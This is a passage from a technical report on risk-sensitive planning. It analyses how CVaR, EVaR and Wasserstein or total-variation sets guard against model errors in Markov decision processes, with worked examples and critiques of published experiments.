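The altered probabilities sum to one at every step because W(h_{t−1}) is the average of W(h_t) over the possible next states. When we multiply the factors along a path, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving W(h_T)/W(h₀). The numerator is ξ(path) because h_T is already a complete path, and the denominator is the average of ξ over all paths, which is one. If W(h_{t−1}) is zero, the altered model never reaches that point, so the adversary can leave the later probabilities unchanged.

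### An adversary without memory

In the published proposition, however, δ_t depends only on the time, the current state, the action and the next state, and P̂ is a Markov model. Such an adversary must treat two runs identically if they reach the same state at the same time. An example that isn't in the paper shows how this limits the adversary.

A run starts at a fixed state and moves to state A or state B with equal probability. It then passes through a common middle state and moves to A or B again, with equal probability. Each visit to A costs 1 and everything else costs 0. There are no decisions and no discounting. The total cost is 2 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 1/4. At α = 3/4, the CVaR is the average cost over the worst three quarters of outcomes, which are the runs that visit A at least once, so it equals (1/4 × 2 + 1/2 × 1)/(3/4) = 4/3.

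The budget is also 4/3. To reach the CVaR, the adversary has to give each of the three paths that visit A a probability of 1/3 and the path that misses A a probability of zero. An adversary with memory can do this. It first raises the probability of A from 1/2 to 2/3. If A occurs, it leaves the last step's probabilities at their nominal values. If B occurs, it makes A certain at the last step. Every path that includes A then has a product of 4/3, either as 4/3 × 1 or as 2/3 × 2.

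Without memory, the adversary must choose one probability a for A at the first step and one probability b for A at the last, whatever happened before. The expected cost is a + b. Both probabilities should be at least 1/2, because replacing a smaller probability p with 1 − p raises the cost without changing the larger of the two factors at that step. The path that visits A twice then sets the tightest limit, 2a × 2b ≤ 4/3, so ab is at most 1/3. For a fixed product, the sum is largest when a and b are as far apart as possible, which here means 1/2 and 2/3. The highest expected cost is therefore 7/6, or about 1.17, compared with about 1.15 when the budget is split evenly.

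| Path | Total cost | Nominal probability | Worst case with memory | Worst case without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A, then B | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| B, then A | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B, then B | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Expected cost | | 1 | 4/3 | 7/6 |

So CVaR is in general only an upper bound on the worst expected cost that the adversary in the paper's notation can cause. The gap can be much wider than in this example. One such case is two days on the short road at α = 0.1, where the second day starts from the same state whatever happened on the first. An adversary without memory does the most damage by raising the accident probability to 0.5 on one day and leaving it at 0.05 on the other. The expected cost is then 69.5, while the CVaR is 110. If the accident probability is instead wrong by the same amount on both days, the budget covers values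 up to 0.158, and the expected cost is at most 48.5.

Most people mean a constant error of this kind when they call a model wrong, and CVaR gives more protection than such an error requires. But the extra protection can change the planner's choice. Suppose an alternative to the A-and-B run always cost 1.25. A planner minimising CVaR at α = 3/4 would take it, since 1.25 is less than 4/3. Yet the run's average cost is 1 in the nominal model and at most 1.17 under any error without memory that fits the budget. Against errors of that kind, the planner accepts an extra cost of 0.25 to avoid an increase of at most 0.17.

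Memory can be a realistic power, though, because a real environment can depend on the past in ways that the model's state leaves out. For example, if the council salts the road after an accident, tomorrow's accident probability depends on today's events, even though the planner's model treats the days as independent. The repaired Proposition 1 also covers errors like this, as long as they stay within the budget.

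### What the adversary has to remember

If the policy looks only at the current state, the adversary needs to remember just one number besides the state and the time. Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *ACReL*, turn Proposition 1 into a game between a learning system and an adversary who can see how much budget is left. (Their system maximises rewards, but the budget works in the same way.) After each step, they divide the remaining budget by the factor for the transition that actually occurred:

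η_{t+1} = η_t / δ_t(s_{t+1})

In the A-and-B example, the budget starts at 4/3. If the first state is A, it falls to 1 and the adversary can do nothing more. If the first state is B, it rises to 2, which is enough to make A certain at the last step. The budget rises when a state occurs that the adversary had made less likely. Godbout and colleagues point out that the adversary can't use this to build up budget deliberately. Under the altered probabilities, the remaining budget here averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2, which is again 4/3.

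Chow and colleagues' value-iteration algorithm adds a running risk level to the state, and the remaining budget is the inverse of that level. Hau and colleagues later refuted the claim that this algorithm finds the best policy. Their counterexample concerns the search for a policy and does not affect the guarantee for any fixed policy.

Chow and colleagues' limit on errors along a path has a predecessor in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012). Mannor and colleagues objected to robust planning in which every parameter takes its worst value at once, which they thought rarely happens. They instead limited how many parameters may deviate from the nominal model, though each deviation can be as large as a given set allows. They justified this limit statistically. If the parameters of 100 states each deviate independently with probability 0.05, their formula implies a probability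 of at least 95% that no more than 11 states deviate. Chow and colleagues instead limit the combined size of the deviations, so many small errors can use up as much of the budget as one large error. Chow and colleagues offer no comparable estimate of how likely real errors are to stay within the budget.

Mannor and colleagues already distinguished an adversary who sees the system's path from one who doesn't. Suppose a system moves from one state to either of two others, and the parameters of only one state may deviate. An adaptive adversary waits to see which state the system reaches and changes that one, while a non-adaptive adversary must choose in advance. In their 2012 paper, they prove that planning against the non-adaptive adversary is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves all such problems quickly. But against the adaptive adversary, a planner can work backwards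 from the last step, treating the number of deviations still available as part of the state.

Chow and colleagues compare their budget with the 2012 model and cite its tractability, but the constraint they refer to by number belongs to the non-adaptive problem, which is hard to solve. The comparison works much better with the adaptive version, which matches the repaired form of their proposition. The remaining difference is that the planner in the adaptive model observes each deviation after it happens, as a helicopter pilot can see a storm. Grand-Clément questions how a planner who sees only the sequence of states could normally know that a transition came from altered probabilities. The guarantee in Proposition 1 doesn't depend on this knowledge, because it applies to a fixed policy and only the imaginary adversary has to keep track of the budget.

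CVaR can also exceed the worst-case expected cost when the policy is randomised. The published version of the paper allows such policies, although the preprint did not. Suppose a policy tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that costs 0 and one that costs 10, and nothing else is random. At α = 0.5 the CVaR is 10. The adversary can alter the environment but not the policy's coin, so the expected cost stays at 5. The CVaR is again a valid upper bound, but it does not equal the worst case. Godbout and Durand restrict their analysis to deterministic policies to keep the environment's randomness separate from the policy's.

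### The grid experiment

Chow and colleagues also tested a policy with low CVaR in a simulation where the planner's model was wrong. The map has 64 by 53 cells, 80 of which contain obstacles. A vehicle starts at (60, 50) and has to reach (60, 2). Each move carries a fuel penalty of 1, and with probability 0.05 the vehicle moves to a random neighbouring cell. Hitting an obstacle carries a penalty of 40 and ends the run. The discount factor is 0.95.

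The researchers computed two policies on the original map: a risk-neutral policy that minimised expected cost (α = 1), and a cautious policy that minimised CVaR at α = 0.11, which corresponds to an error budget of about 9. They then made 20 altered maps by shifting each obstacle, with probability 0.5, to a neighbouring cell in a random direction, as if someone had measured the terrain badly. They ran each policy 20 times on each altered map, for 400 runs per policy. The risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times and the cautious policy 5 times. On successful runs, the mean cost was 18.137 for the risk-neutral policy and 18.878 for the cautious one.

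The difference in failures is striking, and caution raises the mean by only about 4%, but that percentage probably understates the extra distance travelled. The destination is at least 48 moves from the start, so a mean of 18 can't be a count of moves and must be a discounted cost. Discounting compresses the difference, because a route of N moves has a discounted cost of 20 × (1 − 0.95^N), which never exceeds 20 however long the route. Converted back, the two means correspond to routes of roughly 46 and 56 moves, which suggests a detour of around 20%. The conversion is rough, as the first figure is slightly below the possible minimum.

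The means also leave out the failed runs, which makes the risk-neutral policy look better than it was. A crash after k moves has a discounted cost of 20 × (1 − 0.95^k) + 40 × 0.95^k, or 20 + 20 × 0.95^k, so every crash costs more than even the longest successful run. The paper doesn't report when the crashes happened, but if all the risk-neutral policy's crashes came within 48 moves, its mean cost over all 400 runs was at least 19.2. If it typically crashed about halfway, after 24 moves, its mean was about 20.4. The cautious policy's mean was at most 19.1, the figure if all five of its crashes came at the very start. The cautious policy therefore probably had a lower mean cost on the altered maps, as well as being safer.

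It is less clear that this result supports Proposition 1. The proposition covers errors in transition probabilities, but a moved obstacle is an error in the cost map, since entering the obstacle's new cell costs 40 instead of 1. Treating a crash as a transition to a "crashed" state doesn't bring the error within the budget, because the probability of crashing in an empty cell is zero in the planner's model and the adversary cannot raise it.

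The more likely explanation is that the cautious policy kept its distance from obstacles on the original map to guard against random moves, so an obstacle that shifted by one cell was less likely to end up in the vehicle's way. This does protect against a wrong map, but only when the errors are close to hazards the planner already knew about. An obstacle in the middle of what the map showed as open ground would have been as dangerous to the cautious policy as to any other policy that passed there.

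The design also makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement, if any, is related to model error. The paper gives no matching failure counts for the original map, where the risk-neutral policy would presumably also have crashed more often because of the random moves. Since all 20 runs on a map share the same obstacles, the test contains only 20 independent examples of a wrong map.

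## Which model errors the guarantee covers

Fix a policy, and write P(path) for the probability of a complete run in the nominal model and Q(path) for its true probability. The part of Proposition 1 that holds without repairs is this:

if Q(path) ≤ P(path)/α for every path, then E_Q[C] ≤ CVaR_α(C)

Here C is the total cost, and CVaR_α(C) is its CVaR in the nominal model. If no path is more than M times as likely in reality as in the model, the guarantee holds for any α up to 1/M. This condition applies only to paths that the policy can produce, so an error about a region the vehicle never enters does not affect the guarantee. The guarantee limits the cost of the chosen policy, but another policy might still have done better.

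The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the short road's true accident probability is 0.02 instead of 0.05. An ordinary trip is then 0.98/0.95 ≈ 1.03 times as likely as the model predicts, so the condition fails at α = 1. Yet the true expected cost is 11.8, below the predicted 14.5, because the model understated the probability of an ordinary trip.

### Rare events with understated probabilities

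CVaR works well when the planner underestimates the probability of a known hazard, as long as the true probability is no more than 1/α times the estimate. The data give some idea of how large a factor is reasonable. In the table, the driver has records of 100 trips, and the highest plausible accident probability is the upper end of an exact binomial 95% confidence interval.

| Accidents in 100 trips | Nominal probability | Highest plausible probability | Largest α that covers it |
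|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.113 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.054 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.036 | None |

With five recorded accidents, a mild α of 0.44 is enough. The short road's CVaR is then about 20.2, equal to its expected cost at an accident probability of 0.113. With one recorded accident, the highest plausible probability is lower, but the driver needs a stricter α. This is because CVaR limits the ratio between the true and nominal probabilities, and 100 trips give only a rough estimate of that ratio when accidents are rare.

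### Events the model rules out

The last row of the table shows a different kind of problem. CVaR reweights outcomes by multiplying their probabilities, so, as Godbout and Durand point out, a probability of zero stays at zero. The same is true of EVaR. If the model assigns zero probability to an accident on the short road, the road's CVaR is 10 at every α, and even the most cautious driver takes the wrong road when the true accident probability is 0.08.

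The extreme case is a deterministic model, which predicts exactly one next state for each state and action. Under such a model, every non-randomised policy has a single path and a single cost, so its CVaR equals that cost for every α. Lowering α therefore doesn't change the planner's decisions.

Models built by counting recorded transitions have the same gap for any transition missing from the records. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) gives an extreme example. If the true distribution is continuous, it gives probability zero to the finitely many exact values in the records, so a KL ball around the recorded data contains the true distribution with probability zero, however many records there are. The same is true of CVaR's set, since reweighting the records never creates a new value. The bound on expected cost can still hold when the set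 excludes the true distribution, provided the recorded values lie close to all the values that matter, but the gap is a serious problem if the missing value is a disaster.

The simplest remedy is to add noise to the model. A driver with 100 accident-free trips could add two imaginary ones, one of them with an accident, which raises the nominal probability from 0 to 1/102, or 0.0098. At α = 0.27, the guarantee then covers the highest plausible value of 0.036, and the CVaR is 13.3 instead of 10. A broad prior, or an average over several candidate models, can also give some probability to outcomes that the best-fitting model leaves out. But someone must first think of the hazard, and the protection then depends on an invented probability. If the planner adds a hazard with probability ε, the guarantee covers true probabilities up to ε/α. Accident-free records can rule out a large ε but cannot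 justify a small one.

### Sets that allow new outcomes

Another remedy is to drop the limit on likelihood ratios and measure the distance between distributions in some other way. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) recommends this for rare events with yes-or-no outcomes, because sets based on KL divergence exclude any distribution that gives probability to an unrecorded outcome. The paper extends this objection to all φ-divergences, the wider family of measures that average some function φ of the likelihood ratio, but some of them do allow new outcomes. As *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) explains, a φ-divergence excludes all new outcomes if φ grows faster than the ratio itself. This is true of KL divergence but not of total variation, which is also a φ-divergence.

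Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A set with radius ρ lets the adversary move probability ρ to any state. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) uses such sets and notes that they can contain transitions the nominal model lacks. If the model has no accidents on a short road, ρ = 0.08 gives that road a worst-case expected cost of 17.2, so the driver takes the long road. The drawback is that the adversary always moves the probability to the worst state in the model, even if that state is on the other side of the map.

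Wasserstein distance takes account of how far the probability has to move. It is the smallest average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. For a cost function c, a distance d between states and a radius ρ, the worst-case expected cost is

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + E_P[ max over y of (c(y) − λ · d(Z, y)) ] }

where Z is the next state in the nominal model. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, give the equivalent formula for rewards. The number λ acts as a price per unit of distance. The adversary moves an outcome from Z to y only if the extra cost exceeds the price of the move.

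A vehicle's next move costs 1 and, according to a deterministic model, is certain to succeed. Hitting an obstacle d cells from the vehicle's predicted position would instead cost 40. With radius ρ, the adversary can assign a probability of ρ/d to hitting the obstacle, so the worst-case expected cost is 1 + 39ρ/d. For ρ = 0.1, this is 4.9 if the obstacle is one cell away and 1.78 if it is five cells away. CVaR is 1 in both cases. A Wasserstein planner therefore keeps clear of obstacles even when the model contains no randomness.

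This only works if the distance between states is meaningful. Distance on a map is, but it's harder to say how far "accident" is from "arrived safely", and that distance determines how much protection the driver gets. The example also shows why Wasserstein sets can be very cautious, since the adversary can place probability ρ/d at distance d regardless of the nominal model. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and $f$-divergence* (2021) finds that worst-case tail probabilities over these sets are conservative, and that how fast they fall off depends on the radius and the choice of distance but not on the tail of the nominal model.

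According to the 2015 paper on data-driven optimisation, a properly calibrated Wasserstein set around recorded data can serve as a confidence set for the true distribution. Many applications skip this calibration. Huang and colleagues treat their radius as a model parameter and do not claim that the set contains the true distribution. They also warn that equal radii under different distances may not describe comparable errors.

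Researchers have begun to use these sets in sequential problems. Huang and colleagues fit a generative model of the transitions to a fixed dataset, then build a Wasserstein, total-variation, KL or chi-square set around it. Only the first two allow outcomes that the fitted model rules out. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) covers randomised policies in problems of fixed length. *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) distinguishes a set around the distribution of the next state from a set around the noise that enters a fixed equation for the next state. If that equation is wrong, the second kind of set helps only to the extent that different noise could have produced the same result.

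### Small errors at every step

A model can also be slightly wrong everywhere. Suppose a robot slips with probability 0.5 at each step in the model and 0.6 in reality, and each slip adds 1 to the total loss. Over ten steps, the model most underestimates the path with ten slips, which is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times as likely as it predicts, so α must be about 0.16 for the guarantee to hold. Over 200 steps, the factor is about 7 × 10¹⁵, and α must be about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. If the model also contained a one-in-a-trillion catastrophe, it would fill the whole tail, and the planner would in effect be preparing for the absolute worst case.

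By the same arithmetic, a moderate α covers only small errors when they repeat at every step. With α = 0.11 and 200 steps, which Chow and colleagues call the effective horizon of their grid problem, the guarantee covers a repeated error up to a factor of about 1.011. If the model's slip probability is 0.05, the guarantee covers a true probability of at most 0.0506.

This growth also occurs in off-policy evaluation, which uses a similar product of ratios to judge one policy from data collected under another. The variance of the product can grow exponentially with the number of steps, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the "curse of horizon". The survey estimated that variance from 100,000 simulated episodes and got a lower value for 64 steps than for 32, although the true variance cannot be lower. The paths that contribute most of the variance were too rare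 to appear in the sample. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that a model leaves out from outcomes that it treats as too rare, and reports exponential growth in the second case even when the mismatch at each step is mild.

For the robot, though, the path condition is far stricter than necessary. The factor of 7 × 10¹⁵ comes from a run of 200 slips, which will never happen in practice. The true expected cost is 120, compared with 100 in the model, and the model's CVaR reaches 120 at an α of about 0.006. That is still strict, but far less so than the 10⁻¹⁶ the path condition requires. Over ten steps, an α of about 0.6 would be enough instead of 0.16. The gap arises because the costs of many slips add up and no single path matters much. If only an unbroken run of 200 slips had a cost, the path condition would be exactly right.

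EVaR suits this kind of error better. In Grand-Clément's formula, the expected KL divergences of all the steps in a run must sum to no more than log(1/α). Each step of the robot's run adds 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8, or about 0.020. After 200 steps the total is 4.03, so EVaR covers the error at α = 0.018. Its value there is exactly 120, because EVaR's adversary would also raise the slip probability equally at every step. The required α still shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer, to about 2 × 10⁻⁹ after 1,000 steps, so no fixed α protects against a constant error over an unlimited run.

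### Wrong costs

The guarantee uses the same cost function on both sides, so it does not cover errors in that function. Suppose the accident probability of 0.05 is correct, but an accident costs 3,000 instead of the modelled 100. The short road's true expected cost is then 159.5. Its CVaR in the model never exceeds 100, so no α gives a valid bound. If the planner knows that the cost function understates the total cost of a run by at most b, adding b to the CVaR restores the bound. Otherwise the planner has to treat the costs themselves as uncertain.

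### A tail with little data behind it

Even where the guarantee applies, CVaR is calculated from the model's own tail, which is usually the part estimated from the least data. With 100 recorded trips and a true accident probability of 0.05, the estimate p̂ has a standard error of about 0.022. The short road's average cost, 10 + 90p̂, has a standard error of about 2. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10 + 900p̂ (up to a maximum of 100), with a standard error of nearly 20.

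*Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) also describes CVaR as harder to estimate because it concerns a tail event. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) puts numbers on the difficulty. For n independent samples of a cost with finite variance, it proves that

P(|estimate − CVaR_α| > ε) ≤ 8 · exp(−k · n · α² · ε²)

where k depends on the distribution. (The paper writes 1 − α for this report's α.) The number of samples that this bound calls for grows as 1/α², so moving from α = 0.1 to α = 0.01 takes 100 times as many. Heavier tails make it worse. If the variance is infinite and only moments up to order 1.5 are finite, the same move takes 1,000 times as many.

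*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) shows that this kind of growth is real in the hardest cases, and not just the result of a pessimistic upper bound. For systems that maximise rewards, learn from a simulator and apply CVaR again at every step, the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows as 1/α² in both the paper's upper and lower bounds.

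They also prove that no finite number of samples is enough to learn the absolute worst case, and note that the result extends to risk measures applied once to the whole run. Their argument compares a model in which a good outcome is certain with one in which it has probability p, just below one. The two models have very different worst cases, but the probability that N samples from the second model all show the good outcome is p^N. If a disaster has a probability of one in a million, 1,000 samples will miss it 99.9% of the time. Reducing α therefore makes the risk measure depend more on the part of the model that data can least support.

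A poor estimate of CVaR can still be a valid upper bound on the true average cost. Suppose the records show two accidents in 100 trips when the true probability is 0.05. At α = 0.1 the driver calculates a CVaR of 28, far below the true CVaR of 55. But accidents are only 2.5 times as likely as the model predicts, well within the budget of 10, and the true expected cost of 14.5 is below 28. The error uses a factor of 2.5 from the budget and leaves a factor of 4, so 28 is also an upper bound on the true CVaR at α = 0.25, and in this case equals it.

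## Risk over the whole run or at every step

Chow and colleagues apply CVaR once, to the total cost of a complete run. This is static risk. The alternative, nested risk, applies a risk measure ρ again at every step to the risk of what follows. For three steps without discounting, the two versions are

static: ρ(C₀ + C₁ + C₂)

nested: ρ₀(C₀ + ρ₁(C₁ + ρ₂(C₂)))

Here ρ₀, ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the same measure, but ρ₁ uses the probabilities given the outcome of the first step, and ρ₂ uses those given the outcomes of the first two. If ρ is the average, both versions give the same number, because the average of the conditional averages is the overall average. CVaR lacks this property, so its two versions can lead to different plans and protect against different model errors.

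### A plan that stops looking best halfway

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) shows the difference with a small decision tree. (The paper uses rewards; each cost here is 2 minus the reward.) A planner first chooses between a certain cost of 6 and a gamble that has no cost with probability 0.9 and leads to state B with probability 0.1. At B, the planner then chooses between a certain cost of 2 and a gamble that has a cost of 1 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1.

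At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes, as seen from the start, consists of the runs that reach B. If the planner intends to pay 2 there, the CVaR is 2. If the planner intends to gamble, it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. The best plan is therefore to take the chance and gamble if the run reaches B. But a planner who reaches B and then considers the worst tenth of the outcomes still possible finds that the gamble has a CVaR of 4, and pays 2 instead. This is called time inconsistency, because the original plan no longer looks best even though neither the model nor α has changed.

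The reason is that reaching B already used up all the bad luck that α = 0.1 allows for, so at the start the planner counted every outcome after B equally. To follow the original plan, the planner has to raise α from 0.1 to 1 on arriving at B. In terms of model errors, the adversary uses its whole budget of 10 to make B certain and has none left to worsen the odds of the gamble.

Switching plans also invalidates the guarantee. The figure of 1.3 limits the expected cost of the plan that gambles, but a planner who switches incurs a cost of 2 if B is certain in reality. Even for a planner who sticks to the plan, the guarantee limits only the average cost from the start. Suppose B really does have probability 0.1, but the gamble there always costs 4. No path is more than ten times as likely as in the model, and the expected cost from the start is 0.4, which is below 1.3. Yet the planner incurs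 a cost of 4 every time it reaches B.

Gagne and Dayan also compared three planners on a simulated grid. Leaving on the right earns 3, leaving on the left loses 2, and falling off the bottom loses 15. Any move can slip downwards, and moves right slip twice as often as moves left. With α = 0.18, a planner that commits to the static plan heads right from every cell, even in the bottom row. A planner that started in the bottom row with the same α would head left. A planner that reapplies CVaR to the remaining outcomes heads right at first but turns back after a slip. A planner that uses nested CVaR heads left from the start.

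### Working backwards

Nested CVaR gives a consistent plan in the decision tree. At B, paying 2 is better than a gamble with a CVaR of 4, so the value of B is 2. At the start, taking the chance therefore costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. This has a CVaR of 2, which is better than paying 6. The planner takes the chance, intending to pay 2 if it reaches B, and does pay 2 if it gets there.

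Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, define time consistency by comparing two plans that cost the same now. If one of them has no more risk than the other from the next step onwards, whatever happens in between, it must have no more risk today. Static CVaR breaks this rule in the tree. Both plans cost the same at first, and paying 2 has the lower CVaR at B, but the gamble has the lower CVaR from the start. Ruszczyński proved in 2010 that, under mild conditions, every time-consistent measure has the nested form. (The conditions are monotonicity, zero risk for zero costs, and that a cost already known today simply adds to the risk.)

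A nested measure can still depend on the whole history. A Markov risk measure depends only on the current state, which brings back ordinary dynamic programming:

V(s) = min over actions a of [ cost(s, a) + γ · σ(V(s′)) ]

Applying risk at every step changes the Bellman equation only by replacing the expectation over the next state s′ with a one-step risk measure σ, such as CVaR. Value iteration still converges. If two guesses V and W differ by at most d in every state, then V ≤ W + d, so σ(V) ≤ σ(W) + d by monotonicity and translation invariance. Discounting shrinks the gap to at most γd, and each further round shrinks it by the same factor. The resulting policy depends only on the current state, whereas a static CVaR policy also depends on the running risk level.

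### Nested risk as a robust MDP

Iyengar, in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, both published the standard theory of robust MDPs in 2005. It relies on uncertainty sets, or sets of plausible models, that are rectangular, meaning that the adversary can choose the transition probabilities for each state and action separately. The robust Bellman equation is then

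V(s) = min over a of max over p in 𝒫(s, a) of [ cost(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′) · V(s′) ]

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of possible next-state distributions after action a in state s.

Many real uncertainties are not rectangular. Suppose damp air makes one machine fail more often and another less often, and the planner doesn't know the humidity. A rectangular set that covers the high and low failure rates of each machine also includes the case where both fail at their highest rates, which no level of humidity could cause. The budget behind static CVaR is not rectangular either, because a large factor at one step leaves less for the others. Grand-Clément presents stepwise risk as a natural way to get back to rectangular sets.

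In 2012 Osogami, in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proved that minimising nested CVaR is the same problem as solving a particular robust MDP. The proof applies the dual representation at each step, where CVaR becomes the highest expectation over all p with

p(s′) ≤ P(s′ | s, a)/α for every next state s′

Substituting this into the dynamic programming equation gives the robust Bellman equation, so both problems have the same best action in every state. At α = 0.1, the adversary therefore gets a new budget of 10 at every step. The theorem covers runs of fixed length with known costs. If the costs are random, the planner first replaces each with its CVaR, which also guards against errors in the cost probabilities.

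Osogami found sets of this kind inflexible. With a small α, CVaR can ignore good outcomes completely, while an α close to one may allow for too little error. A weighted average of CVaRs at different levels avoids both problems. It corresponds to a concave function g, and the adversary can raise an event's probability from its nominal value t to at most g(t). For CVaR alone, g(t) is the smaller of t/α and 1. Giving equal weight to the plain average and CVaR at α = 0.1 lets the adversary raise the short road's accident probability from 0.05 to 0.275, rather than to the 0.5 allowed by CVaR alone. The road's risk is then 34.75, halfway between its plain average of 14.5 and its CVaR of 55.

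For entropic risk, static and nested versions coincide when there is no discounting, because taking the entropic risk of conditional entropic risks gives the entropic risk of the total. Osogami used this to show that minimising the entropic risk of the total cost C amounts to planning against an adversary who pays for every change:

ER_θ(C) = max over transition models p of { E_p[C] − (1/θ) · E_p[sum of the KL divergences at each step] }

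(The paper prints the penalty multiplied by the risk parameter, but the derivation requires dividing by it.) With discounting, the parameter must be θγᵗ after t steps to preserve the match.

The paper named convex risk measures as a possible next step, and Zhang and colleagues took it in 2023, for discounted problems without a fixed end. In terms of costs, the equation for their soft robust MDP is

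V(s) = min over a of max over p of [ cost(s, a) + γ · ( Σ p(s′) · V(s′) − penalty(p, P) ) ]

Every convex risk measure has a matching penalty on alternative transition models. With that penalty, each stationary policy has the same value in the risk-sensitive MDP as in the penalised robust MDP. If the penalty is zero inside a set of models and infinite outside it, the penalised problem becomes the ordinary robust MDP.

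The match is this close because Zhang and colleagues average over a policy's own randomisation and apply the risk measure only to the environment. Classical Markov risk measures can also penalise the policy's randomisation, and the set the adversary chooses from then depends on the policy. The two definitions agree for deterministic policies.

### The price of a fresh budget

A run of ten independent steps, each costing 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, has a mean total cost of 1. Static CVaR at α = 0.1 is the average cost of the worst tenth of complete runs, all of which have two or more costly steps, and equals about 2.85. Nested CVaR at the same level is 10, because the worst tenth at each step consists entirely of the costly outcome, so every step counts as a certain cost of 1. In the model, the probability that all ten steps are costly is one in ten billion.

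The gap between static and nested CVaR widens as the run gets longer. Over 100 steps the mean is 10, static CVaR is about 15.5 and nested CVaR is 100. Good and bad luck partly cancel in the total, so static CVaR's margin above the mean grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, while the nested margin grows in proportion to it. A planner can compensate by choosing a milder α for nested CVaR, but the α needed to match static CVaR depends on the length of the run. It is about 0.35 for ten steps, which gives 2.85, and about 0.65 for 100. Entropic risk also grows in proportion to the number of steps, but it doesn't treat every step as a disaster. With θ = 1, the total for ten steps is 1.59.

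Gagne and Dayan's decision tree gives a more extreme case. They add three successive events after B, each with probability 0.1, that lead to a cost of 7. From the start, this outcome has a probability of one in 10,000. Nested CVaR at α = 0.1 treats each event in turn as certain, so the planner chooses a cost of 6 at the outset instead.

However, nested CVaR isn't always more cautious than static CVaR at the same α. Suppose a vehicle must cross two stretches of road, with a 0.05 probability of crashing on each, and a crash counts as a loss of 1 and ends the run. The overall crash probability is 0.0975, so static CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.975. Nested CVaR is only 0.75, because its adversary can raise the crash probability to at most 0.5 on each stretch. The static adversary also raises the probability to 0.5 on the first stretch, but if the vehicle crosses safely, it has enough budget to raise the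 probability on the second to 0.95.

### Limiting the number of deviations

Mannor and colleagues limit the number of deviations in a run, which is a compromise between static and nested CVaR. In the ten-step example, suppose a step that deviates can have any probability of being costly, up to 1. Each deviation then adds at most 0.9 to the expected cost, so the worst-case expected cost with m deviations is 1 + 0.9m. Two deviations give 2.8, which is close to static CVaR, and ten give 10, the same as nested CVaR.

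The planner can solve the adaptive version by working backwards. At a step with d deviations left, the worst case is the larger of two costs: the expected cost if the adversary leaves the step alone and keeps all d, and the highest expected cost if it alters the step and keeps d − 1. The planner chooses the action that minimises this larger cost. Keeping count of the deviations multiplies the number of states by m + 1.

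If each of the ten steps deviates independently with probability 0.05, Mannor and colleagues' formula gives a limit of three deviations at the 95% level. But if the planner misjudged a quantity that affects every step, all ten deviate.

### Learning with nested risk

Estimating risk is also difficult for a system that has to learn its policy from experience, because one observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of the average cost that follows but not, in general, of a risk measure such as CVaR. Ruszczyński and Zhang simulate a small batch of N next states from the same state and action, take the worst, and average over batches. This average is itself a coherent risk measure. With N = 2, it can raise an event's probability from t to at most 2t − t², so in the ten-step example each 0.1 becomes 0.19 and the total is 1.9.

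Ruszczyński and Zhang also prove a bound on regret, the total extra cost during learning compared with the best policy. For runs of H steps, the bound contains the factor N^(H−1). With N = 2, this factor is 512 for 10 steps and more than 500,000 for 20. Actual regret may be far lower, but the theory so far gives only a weak guarantee for long runs.

*Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (Patel and Ruszczyński, 2026) applies the same measure to a simulated underwater robot that collects information and must deliver it at transmission points. A neural network selects the robot's destination, either the nearest collection point or the nearest transmission point, and a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the route. The robot never crashed in training, but some tests added a probability of destruction at each step. The table gives mean rewards over 300 new environments; higher is better.

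| Crash probability per step | Risk-neutral policy | Risk-averse policy (N = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 229.3 | 220.0 |
| 0.05 | 127.2 | 129.4 |
| 0.10 | 38.0 | 51.7 |

The risk-averse policy does about 4% worse without crashes and better with them. However, the improvements are uncertain. At the higher crash rate, the reported spread of results implies a standard error of at least 13 for each mean, about the size of the gain. Both policies ran in the same environments, which should make the comparison more precise, but the paper doesn't report by how much.

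Patel and Ruszczyński attribute the gains to the dual representation, arguing that the set of models behind the risk measure contains the altered ones. This is doubtful because their training method represented destruction only through the discount factor. The simulated next states never included a crash, so the risk measure could not make one more likely. A simpler explanation is that the risk-averse robot delivered its information sooner instead of carrying a large load over long distances, so it would lose less in a crash. The method also has no proof of convergence.

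### Which version suits which errors

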